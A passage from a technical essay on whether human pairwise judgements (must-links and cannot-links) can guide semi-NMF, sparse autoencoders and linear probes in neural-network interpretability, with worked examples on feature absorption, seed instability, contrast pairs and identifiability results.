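The example also assumed that we knew there were two features. With three columns, the factorisation could give b a feature of its own, (1, 2, 1), and each input would have one feature, as in k-means. This solution has three non-zero coefficients, one fewer than the correct solution, so it would have a lower sparsity penalty. The must-links are now useful because this solution violates them, since b shares no feature with a or c. The cannot-link, which was the only informative answer with two columns, wouldn't help here because this solution already satisfies it.

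We don't know the right number of features for a real layer, and more isn't always better. Shafran and colleagues usually got higher detection scores with more features, but in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B the scores fell as the number grew. They suggest that there may have been more features than meaningful concepts in that layer's data.

The result can also depend on the starting point. Gillis and Kumar show that finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even with one feature, and that sometimes no best solution exists. In the example, as e approaches 1, z₁ and z₂ become nearly opposite and the codes grow without limit, while the fit stays perfect. A penalty on the size of the codes prevents this growth but doesn't remove the local minima.

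Despite local minima, we could still use the pairs to choose between solutions, leaving them out of the fitting. We could run ordinary sparse semi-NMF from ten starting points, then ask a person about pairs on which the ten solutions disagree. Four well-chosen answers could be enough to pick one solution. This can't produce a good solution if none of the ten is good, but it needs very few answers and avoids the problem described next.

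### A few pairs among a million inputs

The codes in Y are free parameters, so the factorisation can satisfy a constraint by changing the codes of the two inputs in the pair without changing the features. Suppose the features stay at e = 0.5. The factorisation can still satisfy the cannot-link by describing a using only z₁ and c using only z₂. The best approximation of a is then (1, 0.5, −0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. The error for c is the same, so avoiding the penalty this way gives the pair a total squared error of 1.

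Raising α doesn't help, because the escape adds 1 to J however large α is. If there are a million other inputs and the wrong features fit each one better by more than a millionth, which noise could easily cause, minimising J keeps the wrong features and makes an exception for a and c. The constraint would look satisfied without changing how the factorisation fits any other input.

Giving the constrained inputs more weight in the fitting error would discourage exceptions. With a weight of 1,000 on a and c, the exception would add 1,000 to the error instead of 1. But a few hundred heavily weighted inputs could then distort the features to fit the noise in those inputs. Another remedy is to compute every code from the activations by one fixed rule, as sparse autoencoders do, so that the code of a can't change unless the codes of similar inputs change with it.

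## What a constraint means for a sparse autoencoder

Like semi-NMF, a sparse autoencoder describes each input with a non-negative code and a dictionary of directions, but it learns an encoder, a fixed rule for computing the codes, during training. Training uses only the activations, which provide no information about which inputs belong together, so a must-link or cannot-link constraint has to be added as an extra term in the loss.

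### From activations to codes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe the two standard designs. Both process an activation vector h in three steps:

1. The encoder gives each latent a score, sᵢ = eᵢ · h + bᵢ, where eᵢ holds one weight per neuron and bᵢ is an offset.
2. An activation rule turns the scores into a code y. A *ReLU* autoencoder sets yᵢ = max(0, sᵢ). A *TopK* autoencoder does the same for the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero.
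3. The decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = Dy + d, where each column of D is the direction of one latent and d is another offset.

Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to reduce the loss, which for the ReLU design is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of y). The TopK design drops the second term because it already limits the number of active latents.

A sparse autoencoder already allows features to overlap. In the three-neuron layer of the previous section, the features are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the mixed input is b = (1, 2, 1). If the encoder's first latent reads only neuron 1 and its second reads only neuron 3, the code for b is (1, 1). The decoder then adds the two features and returns b exactly.

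### Adding a pair to the loss

For a statement about two inputs, we can reuse the penalties proposed for semi-NMF, α yₐ · y_b for a cannot-link and β max(0, τ − yₐ · y_b) for a must-link. The product yₐ · y_b is zero exactly when the two inputs share no active latent. Nobody appears to have trained an autoencoder on human answers in this way. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) uses a similar loss, which lowers the product of each input's code with the codes of all the other inputs in the batch, relative to its product with itself. This acts like a weak cannot-link between every pair of inputs in the batch, including pairs that share a concept.

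A person who must-links two inputs doesn't say why they belong together, so the autoencoder can satisfy the constraint with a feature the person didn't have in mind. Suppose the inputs are two English texts about dogs. If one latent responds to English text with strength 1, the product of the codes is at least 1. With τ = 1, this satisfies the must-link even if the autoencoder has learned nothing about dogs. If no such latent exists, training can satisfy every must-link at once by creating a latent that is active on every input and using the offset d to cancel its effect on the reconstruction.

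Cannot-links have the opposite problem. A cannot-link between a text about dogs and a tax form incurs a penalty as long as the English latent responds to both, even if the two texts have nothing of interest in common. Training can avoid the penalty by making that latent stop responding to one of them, which turns a correct latent for English into one for, say, "English, except tax forms".

We could exclude from the product any latent that is active on more than, say, a tenth of the inputs. This would remove the English latent, but in a collection of texts about pets it would also remove "animal". Alternatively, the annotator could name the concept, but they would then be providing a label instead of a constraint.

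### Splitting and absorption

Autoencoders produce latents with exceptions even without cannot-links. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that doesn't activate on "Lily" because another latent activates only on that name. This is called *feature absorption*. In *feature splitting*, the general latent is missing. For example, an autoencoder may have separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

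Splitting could mean that the network has the finer features, but it can also occur when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test on data from only two clusters, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary, where the loss counts both reconstruction error and sparsity.

Sparsity also explains absorption. Let the direction for "animal" be (1, 0) and the direction for "dog" be (0, 1). A picture of some other animal has the vector (1, 0), and a picture of a dog, which is also an animal, has the vector (1, 1). Two sets of latents rebuild both pictures exactly:

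| | True latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of latent 2 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Code of "animal" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code of "animal and dog" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Active latents, both pictures | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of both codes | 3 | 2.41 |
| Product of the two codes | 1 | 0 |

In the second column, latent 2 means "dog, and therefore animal", and latent 1 means "animal, except dogs". The encoder does this by subtracting the dog component from the score of latent 1. The absorbing latents are sparser whether we count active latents or add up their strengths. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an idealised pair of latents under both the ReLU penalty and the TopK rule. With TopK, the dog picture needs one fewer latent, which leaves one free to represent something else.

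### Must-links against sparsity

A must-link between the two pictures rules out the absorbing latents, because with those latents the pictures' codes have no active latent in common. A cannot-link between the dog and a car doesn't rule them out, since both sets of latents satisfy it. In general, an autoencoder can satisfy a cannot-link by turning latents off, which sparsity also rewards, but a must-link may require it to keep a latent on.

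However, Shi and colleagues report that allowing too few active latents encourages latents to mix correlated features. If cats and cars often appear together, one latent may come to represent both. A cat alone and a car alone then share that latent, so a cannot-link between them works against sparsity.

The must-link may need a very large weight. The two columns of the table are the ends of a continuous range, in which the score of latent 1 is the animal component minus δ times the dog component. The true latents have δ = 0 and the absorbing ones have δ = 1. The reconstruction is still exact at every value in between if the direction of latent 2 tilts to match. The dog picture's code is (1 − δ, √(1 + δ²)), and its sum falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

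The product with the other animal's code is 1 − δ, so one must-link with τ = 1 adds a penalty of βδ. If δ is small, n dog pictures together save about nλδ in the sparsity penalty, so the must-link keeps δ at zero only if β is at least nλ. With 10,000 dog pictures, β would have to be at least 10,000 times λ, or there would have to be many must-links. A must-link that required only some shared activity wouldn't be enough, because with δ = 0.9 latent 1 is still active on both pictures, though at a tenth of its proper strength on the dog picture.

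Absorption also occurs in real models. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with a latent for words that begin with S. This latent did not activate on "short", but a latent for that one word did. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The "short" latent therefore carried the information about the first letter. In a benchmark of seven autoencoder designs, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction but made absorption worse in every design except the *Matryoshka* autoencoder, in which smaller sets of latents, nested inside larger ones, must also reconstruct the input.

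Intermediate values of δ seem to be common too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) compared six designs on image models and found "soft" absorption, in which the general latent stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but remained prone to the soft kind. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent hierarchies might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

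The missing cases may not all be mistakes. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the latent for S responded to something like "s near the start" of a token. It missed 682 tokens that begin with s, and 306 of those instead activated a latent for the fragment "st", which also responded to "estanding". Across the autoencoders they examined, about half of the tokens that activated such absorbing latents didn't begin with the letter in question. These latents only partly overlap with the general one, unlike "dog", which lies entirely inside "animal". A person who must-links "short" and "small" because they share a first letter would push the autoencoder towards a first-letter feature, whether or not the network uses one.

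### Statements about latents

A person could also compare two latents rather than two inputs. A must-link would then mean "merge these", and a cannot-link would mean "keep them apart". A must-link between the animal and dog latents would erase the difference between them, whereas one between the pictures of the dog and the other animal preserves the animal latent.

Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, automates a similar judgement. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar direction and adds a penalty of ρ² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖). Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if the similarity is negative, and zᵢ lists the strengths of latent i across a batch of inputs.

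Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 in eight inputs. A single latent for it has a norm of √8, or 2.83. If two latents each cover four of the inputs, their norms add up to 2 + 2 = 4, so merging them lowers the penalty. The usual sparsity penalty is 8λ in both cases. The method also penalises the absorbing latents in the table, whose cosine similarity is 0.71, but not the true latents, which are at right angles.

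On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, C²R reduced both splitting and absorption compared with the standard design, without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced both further but reconstructed the activations less well.

Similar directions can represent different concepts. The tabby and Siamese directions from the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.91, so C²R would apply 83% of the full penalty to them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. A cannot-link from someone who knows cat breeds could switch off the penalty for the tabby and Siamese pair. This might use human answers efficiently, because the program would ask only about each latent's nearest neighbour, but it remains untested.

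Another weakness of statements about latents is that they apply to only one trained autoencoder. Training again with a different random *seed* (the number that sets the random starting values) produces different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in autoencoders with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU ones.

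Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 that differed only in the seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Stability also depends on how many latents are active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. These studies use different autoencoders, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

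Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents, taken together, span much the same subspace in every run, so they aren't just noise. Each run seems to learn different directions within that subspace. Pair statements could in principle determine which directions a run learns, as one cannot-link did for the three-neuron layer. But the benefit may be small. Removing unstable latents barely affected reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones. The word "substring" also appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones, so many unstable latents probably respond to pieces of words that an annotator comparing meanings would ignore.

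Statements about inputs don't have this problem. The two pictures remain the same after retraining, and so does the answer.

### What a latent can represent

An autoencoder cannot satisfy some statements about inputs, however it is trained. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's inputs from all the others.

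The condition depends on the *convex hull* of a set of points, which is the smallest region that contains them and the straight line between any two points in the region. For a single latent to represent a concept, the concept's convex hull must not touch the convex hull of all other inputs. If several latents can work together, so that an input counts only when all of them are active, the concept's hull only has to avoid the other inputs themselves. In both conditions, the other inputs include their limit points. These results show when suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them.

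The triangle of features in two dimensions mostly passes the stricter test. Inputs with feature 1, alone or with one other feature, have a first coordinate of at least 0.5, and inputs without it have a first coordinate of at most 0, so one latent can separate the two groups. The exception is the input with all three features, which no encoder can distinguish from the empty input.

The same geometry makes some constraints incompatible. A must-link between two inputs always conflicts with a cannot-link between either of them and an input on the straight line between them. Suppose a layer represents temperature along a line, with a text about frost at 0, one about a mild day at 5 and one about a heatwave at 10. Someone must-links frost and the heatwave as extreme weather, and cannot-links the mild day with each of them. If a ReLU latent has a positive score at 0 and at 10, its score at 5 is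 the average of the two, so the latent is also active on the mild day. Adding more latents doesn't help, because the same is true of each one.

Zhang and colleagues' results on convex hulls cover only ReLU autoencoders, because a TopK latent can have a positive score and still be inactive if others score higher. But TopK doesn't resolve this conflict either. Suppose latent A is active for frost and the heatwave but not for the mild day. Then k other latents must outrank A on the mild day. Scores change linearly along the line from frost to the heatwave, so each of those k latents also outranks A at one end or the other. They can't all outrank A at the same end, because A is active at both. At least one of them must therefore outrank A for frost and at least one for the heatwave, and any latent that outranks an active latent is also active. All k are active for the mild day, so it still shares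 a latent with each of the others.

If the layer also had a separate direction for extreme weather, the mild day would no longer lie on the line and the conflict would disappear. Such a conflict therefore suggests that the layer doesn't represent the annotator's concept in a form that a latent can detect.

With many neurons, exact conflicts will be rare, but this also makes it easy to satisfy the statements without learning anything. In a layer with 768 neurons, a hyperplane can divide 769 inputs in any way, unless all of them lie on a single hyperplane. For any two of those inputs, some latent could respond to them and to none of the other 767. An encoder with enough latents could therefore satisfy every statement about the 769 inputs with private latents, much like the private clusters described earlier.

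A private latent may also add little to the sparsity penalty. One that responds to just the two must-linked pictures might add only a few λ, while undoing absorption for 10,000 dog pictures adds about 5,900λ. The private latent would add more if it also responded to many pictures that nobody had compared. A fixed encoder therefore makes exceptions harder than semi-NMF does, but it doesn't prevent them. Someone would have to check the result on pairs left out of training.

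Combinations of latents also complicate cannot-links. Zhang and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines purity and coverage and has a maximum of 1, to measure how well trained latents matched known classes. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, one ReLU latent scored 0.446, and requiring five to be active together raised the score to 0.768. For 13 of 15 image and text concepts, the best ReLU score came from several latents together, but for 12 of the 15, the best score overall came from a single TopK latent.

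Suppose "tench" corresponds to latents 1 and 2 being active together, and a picture of something else activates only latent 1. This representation correctly distinguishes the picture from a tench, but a correct cannot-link constraint between the two would still penalise it because both activate latent 1. To avoid this, the penalty would have to apply to combinations of latents, and we would first need to know which combinations matter.

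### Latents as topics

Latents may be better understood as themes than as precise features, as Girrbach and Akata (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*. In their model, an embedding (the vector for a whole text or image) is a sum of many small contributions, each from one topic, plus noise. They assume that all of a topic's contributions point in the same direction and that the strengths of different topics are independent. With a suitable prior, the most probable strengths are then the ones that minimise the squared error plus a constant times the sum of the strengths, which is the loss of a ReLU autoencoder.

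The derivation shows that the loss is suitable for finding topics, but not that the latents are topics, because we would get the same loss by assuming that each latent's strength independently follows an exponential distribution, without mentioning topics. The independence assumption also fails for the "animal" and "dog" latents, because every dog is an animal, and this is where absorption occurs.

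If latents are themes, though, "do these two texts have a theme in common?" is a natural question to ask an annotator. The answers would help organise a collection of texts, but we would learn less from them about how the network works. Girrbach and Akata also think that single latents may be poorly suited to controlling a model. Their method faces a problem similar to that of the English latent. When they describe latents by their associated words, they use a separate background distribution to account for common words, so that no topic has to. A background latent that doesn't count towards the pair penalty could similarly account for what most inputs have in common.

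They then use k-means to merge thousands of latents into a smaller number of topics. Constraints on latents could guide this step without retraining the autoencoder, but k-means would still put each latent in only one topic. The constrained topic models described earlier apply must-links to words instead of latents.

### Labels in place of pairs

Several methods already train autoencoders with human supervision, but they use labels. The simplest labels are those of Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, where each question about a person concerns exactly one of six relations, such as birth city or employer. They first train an ordinary autoencoder on activations from GPT-2. They then reserve one latent for each relation, leave 10,000 others free, and continue training with three extra terms in the loss:

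- The reserved latent for the labelled relation should be the most active of the six.
- The reserved latents should be uncorrelated with the free ones.
- A small classifier should be able to predict the answer to the question from the reserved latents alone.

In the middle layers, the reserved latents identified the relation perfectly on test questions and 91% of the time with new phrasings. Yang and colleagues also added the direction of a different relation's latent to the activations. At the best strength, the model then gave the answer for that relation in about 85% of cases, though the paper's abstract gives 94.8%. For example, when asked about a person's birth date, it named the person's university.

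Yang and colleagues also report that the effective number of latents per relation fell from hundreds or thousands to about one. This overstates the change, because they define the measure over the six reserved latents. It can't exceed six there, so the figures for the ordinary autoencoder must come from a wider count. The measure also misses any information about the relation that remains in the free latents, and there can be a lot of it. Without the second term, the reserved latents still identified the relation for 69% of new phrasings, but the swaps worked only 5% of the time. A pair penalty on a few reserved latents would probably need a similar term.

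Pairs could replace the relation labels here because each question involves only one relation. Given one example of each relation, at most five comparisons are enough to identify the relation in a new question. But the first term applies a softmax to the reserved latents, so their values must sum to one. A question about two relations would have to split that total between two latents, as the cat on a car did with soft assignments.

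The method in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* allows overlap. It requires a list of the concepts, such as "blond hair", "boat" or "coffee cup", in each of about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each concept has a block of ten units, which the method sets to zero for every prompt without that concept. It then trains the decoder and the values in each block to rebuild the prompts' embeddings. The researchers inspected more than 50 images, and swapping the blocks for brown and blond hair changed the hair colour in all of them, although other details sometimes changed too. However, a concept has the same values in every prompt that contains it, so it can't vary in strength.

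Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, remove that restriction. Their labels also list the concepts in each image, and each concept has a group of directions. Groups for absent concepts are set to zero, but the others can have any non-negative coefficients, so the part of the code for "animal" can differ between a dog and a horse. They tested this by using one concept in a picture to search for similar pictures. The table shows average precision among the top 20 results for the COCO dataset, with embeddings from the largest of three CLIP image models:

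| Search method | Same broad concept | Same finer concept |
|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 0.794 | 0.694 |
| Autoencoder with human labels | 0.975 | 0.810 |
| The same, with signed coefficients | 0.936 | 0.664 |
| Autoencoder with labels guessed by CLIP | 0.891 | 0.689 |

The labels covered only 12 broad concepts, yet they also improved the search for finer ones, such as dogs among animals. Pair statements are often broad too, so they may help in the same way. The guessed labels, which require only the concepts' names, helped with broad concepts but not with finer ones. The lower scores with signed coefficients also support keeping codes non-negative.

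Pairs are a poor substitute for these labels when every picture is a mixture of concepts. If two pictures have nothing in common, each concept is missing from at least one of them, but the pair doesn't show which one, and SLiCC needs that information. Comparing a picture with 12 pure examples, each containing a single concept, would give the same information as 12 labels. But it would also take 12 answers, and once we have such labels, we can learn a direction for each concept without training an autoencoder.

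## What a constraint means for a probe

A probe learns one direction for one concept. The usual kind, a *linear probe*, takes an activation vector h and computes the probability that the input has the concept:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight per neuron, b is an offset, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. *Logistic regression* finds the w and b that make a set of yes-or-no labels as probable as possible. The *difference-in-means* direction needs no training. It is the average activation of the inputs with the concept, μ⁺, minus the average of those without it, μ⁻:

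θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Overlap causes no logical conflict because each concept has its own labels. A picture of a cat on a car is labeled "yes" for both cats and cars, and the two probes' outputs never have to match. The drawback is that somebody has to name the concept before training starts.

### Two directions from the same labels

The three-neuron layer from the semi-NMF example shows how the two methods differ. Its features are cat, (1, 1, 0), and car, (0, 1, 1). Suppose four kinds of picture are equally common: those with neither, only a cat, only a car, and both. The pictures with a cat average (1, 1.5, 0.5) and the others average (0, 0.5, 0.5). The difference is θ = (1, 1, 0), which is the cat direction.

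Logistic regression gives a different answer. If a flat boundary can separate the two groups, the weights tend towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that is (1, 0.5, −0.5), which is 30 degrees away from the cat direction and has a negative weight on a neuron that has nothing to do with cats. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why this happens. The cat and car directions aren't at right angles, so the probe tilts until cars no longer affect its score:

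| Score (θ · h or w · h) | Neither | Car | Cat | Cat on a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The tilted direction is better for detecting the feature, though the difference in means is a better estimate of the feature itself. For example, a car at three times the normal strength would score 3 by the difference in means, more than a plain cat, but still 0 by logistic regression. For classification, Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference in means, θ, by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages, which tilts it similarly. On true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models, they found the two methods about equally accurate, but the difference-in-means directions had more effect on the models' outputs.

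Superposition by itself doesn't spoil the difference in means. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, with all eight inputs equally common, the method returns exactly f1 for feature 1, although no probe can tell the full input from the empty one. More generally, suppose the concept matches feature i, and every feature is either absent or present at strength one. Then:

θ = fᵢ + Σ over other features of (pⱼ⁺ − pⱼ⁻) fⱼ

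Here pⱼ⁺ is the share of inputs with the concept that contain feature j, and pⱼ⁻ is the same share among inputs without the concept. A feature that is equally common in both groups contributes nothing, however much its direction overlaps with fᵢ.

### From labels to pairs and back

Twenty labelled inputs give 190 statements, one for each pair, that the two labels are the same or different. As with the two groups of ten pictures earlier, 19 well-chosen statements determine the rest. With only two possible labels, any 19 that connect all twenty inputs are enough, because two inputs that both differ from a third must have the same label. The statements split the inputs into two groups, but it takes the label of one input to know which group has the concept.

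The connection also holds for probes that make mistakes. If a probe is wrong about a share e of the inputs, it misjudges a random pair when it is wrong about exactly one of the two, so the share of misjudged pairs is r = 2e(1 − e). *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2020) gives the reverse formula:

e = ½ − ½√(1 − 2r)

A probe that is wrong on 9.5% of pairs is wrong on 5% of labels, after swapping its two sides if necessary. Reducing the errors on pairs therefore reduces the errors on labels. This result requires two classes and independently drawn inputs.

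The same paper shows that pairs alone are enough to resolve the swap if the sides are unequal in size and we know which is larger. If 30% of pictures have a cat, 49% of random pairs have no cat in either picture and 9% have one in both, so most "same" pairs come from the larger side. Most concepts are rare, so the smaller side usually has the concept.

"Same label" does not mean "share the concept", though:

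| Pair | Same label for "cat" | Both have a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cat, cat on a car | yes | yes |
| Plain cat, plain car | no | no |
| Plain car, empty street | yes | no |

If 5% of pictures have a cat, 90.5% of random pairs have the same label, but nearly all of these are pairs with no cat, and only 0.25% of random pairs share a cat. *Multi-Class Classification from Noisy-Similarity-Labeled Data* (2020) defines similarity as having the same label, and warns that methods designed for correct pair labels get worse when some are wrong. An annotator who instead answered "do both have a cat?" would be wrong, by that definition, about roughly 90% of pairs. The answers would also be inconsistent, because they would imply that any three pictures without cats have three different labels, when only two labels exist.

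The question about sharing has the advantage that a "yes" shows both pictures have a cat, so there are no sides to swap. If at least two of the twenty pictures have a cat, the 190 answers identify every cat picture. If fewer than two do, every answer is "no".

### When pairs are worth asking for

For a concept that people can name, labels work better than comparisons. Nineteen comparisons and one label can give the same information as twenty labels, but each comparison requires looking at two inputs, and if the comparisons form a chain, one mistake gives every input after it the wrong label.

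Pairs are more useful when a person can see a likeness but can't name it. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* that it is easier to collect pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. Pairs also help when nobody has a list of the concepts. But a probe still needs every answer to be about the same kind of likeness. Suppose the question is only whether two pictures have anything in common. A picture of a cat on a car has something in common with a picture of a cat alone and with a picture of a car alone, but those two have nothing in common with each other. No single set of yes-or-no labels fits these answers, just as no partition does.

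One remedy would be to show two pictures that are alike in the intended way and ask whether a third is like them in that same way. This specifies the similarity without naming it, so each answer labels the third picture for a concept that has no name yet.

Enough pairs can train a classifier about as well as labels can. In an early demonstration, *Neural Network-Based Clustering Using Pair-Wise Constraints*, Hsu and Kira (2015) trained networks on every pairwise constraint that the labels implied. On the MNIST digits, accuracy was 99.6% with pairs and 99.4% with labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was 73.4% with pairs and 73.7% with labels. With only six examples of each digit, pairs did worse than labels, at 79.4% against 82.4%, which they attribute to additional local minima.

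The 2015 loss failed on deeper networks. *Multi-class Classification without Multi-class Labels* (Hsu, Lv and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with the must-link and cannot-link losses described earlier for soft assignments. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network had an error rate of 5.6% with the new losses, 79.9% with the 2015 loss and 6.5% when trained on class labels. On CIFAR-100, a shallower network had an error rate of 36.1% when trained on pairs and 35.4% when trained on class labels.

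Training on pairs can work well, as these results show, but it can require many pairs. MNIST's 60,000 training images form 1.8 billion pairs, and Hsu and Kira needed only 1,200 of them, chosen at random, to get clusters in which more than 90% of the digits belonged to the cluster's main class. CIFAR-10 needed 400,000 pairs to reach 80%, and the clusters were worse on new images. At five seconds each, labeling 400,000 pairs would take about 560 hours. A probe has far fewer weights to learn than these networks, so it should need fewer pairs.

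Another approach is to predict the constraints for pairs that nobody has compared. In *A Classification-Based Approach to Semi-Supervised Clustering with Pairwise Constraints*, Śmieja, Struski and Figueiredo (2020) train one network to predict whether a pair is a must-link or a cannot-link, use it to label the remaining pairs, and train a second network on the result. In their analysis, must-links provide most of the useful information, incorrect must-links do the most harm, and cannot-links mainly push the clusters towards equal sizes. Equal sizes would be wrong for a probe that detects a rare concept, since the inputs with that concept should form a much smaller group than the rest.

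### Contrast pairs

A *contrast pair* is two inputs that differ in one intended respect, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Poland" for the concept of truth. It is a cannot-link constraint that also specifies the concept, which input has it, and that the two inputs should otherwise match.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes three ways to turn contrast pairs into a direction. Activation Addition subtracts one activation from the other in a single pair. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs. Representation Engineering takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction in which they vary most.

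Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences between paired activations. That average equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so the method gives the difference-in-means direction. Pairing helps because subtraction cancels whatever the two inputs share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If every picture with a cat is paired with one that is identical except for the cat, all other features are equally common in both groups, and only the cat direction remains.

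A principal component could also work with cannot-links that don't identify which input has the concept. If the order within each pair is random, the differences point in opposite directions along one line, so their average is close to zero. The principal component recovers the line, but not which direction along it means "cat".

All of this depends on the pairs differing only as intended. Suppose that cars are more common in pictures with cats than in pictures without them. In the three-neuron layer, the difference in means is then:

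| Cars among pictures with and without a cat | Direction | Angle from the cat direction | Score of a plain cat | Score of a plain car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | (1, 1, 0) | 0° | 2 | 1 |
| 80% and 20% | (1, 1.6, 0.6) | 22° | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 100% and 0% | (1, 2, 1) | 30° | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the direction is the cat feature plus 0.6 times the car feature. A threshold of 2.4, halfway between the two class averages, still classifies all four kinds of picture correctly, so the car feature can't be detected from the accuracy. But adding this direction to the activations to make the network represent a cat would also add 0.6 times the car feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found the same problem in trained classifiers, which often had high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlated with the concept.

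Contrast pairs give the same contaminated direction if removing the cat also removes a car in 60% of the pairs. More pairs of the same kind don't help, because their average converges to the wrong direction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as common sources of contamination, and warns that some imbalance can remain even after deliberate balancing.

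Logistic regression is less sensitive to how common each combination is, but it needs examples that separate the concepts. If every picture has either both a cat and a car or neither, it also finds (1, 2, 1). Adding one picture of a plain car, labelled "no", changes the direction with the widest gap to exactly (1, 1, 0). The corresponding pair statement is that the plain car and the empty picture have the same label for "cat". One such statement can be more useful than thousands of statements about pictures where cats and cars always occur together.

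In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. Inserting "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction found only from the statements without "not" might therefore represent likely text, or a close association between city and country, instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark also train probes on both sets together, so that the two correlations offset each other.

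Random labelling mistakes do less damage than this. If the two classes are equally large and 10% of the labels in each are wrong, the difference in means shrinks to 80% of its length but keeps its direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that mixing in examples of a different behaviour, unlike random mislabelling, systematically changed the direction. Estimating the means robustly corrected part of the error in some cases, but in one case where the two behaviours were correlated, it moved the direction towards the unwanted behaviour.

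### What pairs can identify in theory

Several theorems state when pairs are enough to recover all the underlying factors. Most are about models that learn to represent images, so applying them here means treating the activation vector as the image and the network's features as the factors.

Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, study pairs of images in which a single known factor changes by an unknown amount. They prove that if we know only which factor changed, two images with the same value of a factor may still get different codes.

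Shu and colleagues require two properties of a unit that represents a factor such as an object's size. The unit is *consistent* if the size stays the same whenever the unit does, and *restricted* if changing the unit changes only the size. Pairs that share a known factor (must-links on a named concept) guarantee consistency, and pairs in which only that factor changes (contrast pairs) guarantee restrictedness.

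Neither property implies the other. In one counterexample, one factor is an angle and the other two are the coordinates of a point spread evenly over a disc. A model can use its first unit for the angle and also rotate the point by that angle. Because a rotated disc looks the same, the model still produces the right distribution of pairs that share the angle. The first unit is consistent with the angle, but changing that unit also moves the point. Pairs of both kinds for one factor would rule this out, as would pairs of either kind for every factor.

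The guarantees assume that we know which factors each pair shares, that the model reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly, and that every factor can be recovered from the observation. They also require, roughly, that we can get from one combination of factors to another by changing some of them at a time, without passing through impossible combinations. The triangle fails the recoverability requirement if all three features can occur together, because an input with all three has the same vector as an input with none. If at most two are ever active, and always at strength one, each vector comes from only one combination of features. Superposition therefore satisfies this requirement only when the features are sparse enough.

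Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, don't require anyone to know which factors a pair shares. Their theorem recovers every factor, up to reordering and rescaling each one (possibly unevenly), under these assumptions:

- The factors are independent and vary continuously.
- A smooth function with a smooth inverse produces the observation from the factors.
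- The number of factors that change is known and the same for every pair.
- For each factor, two randomly chosen pairs have some chance of having that factor, and no other, among the shared factors of both.
- The amount of data is unlimited.

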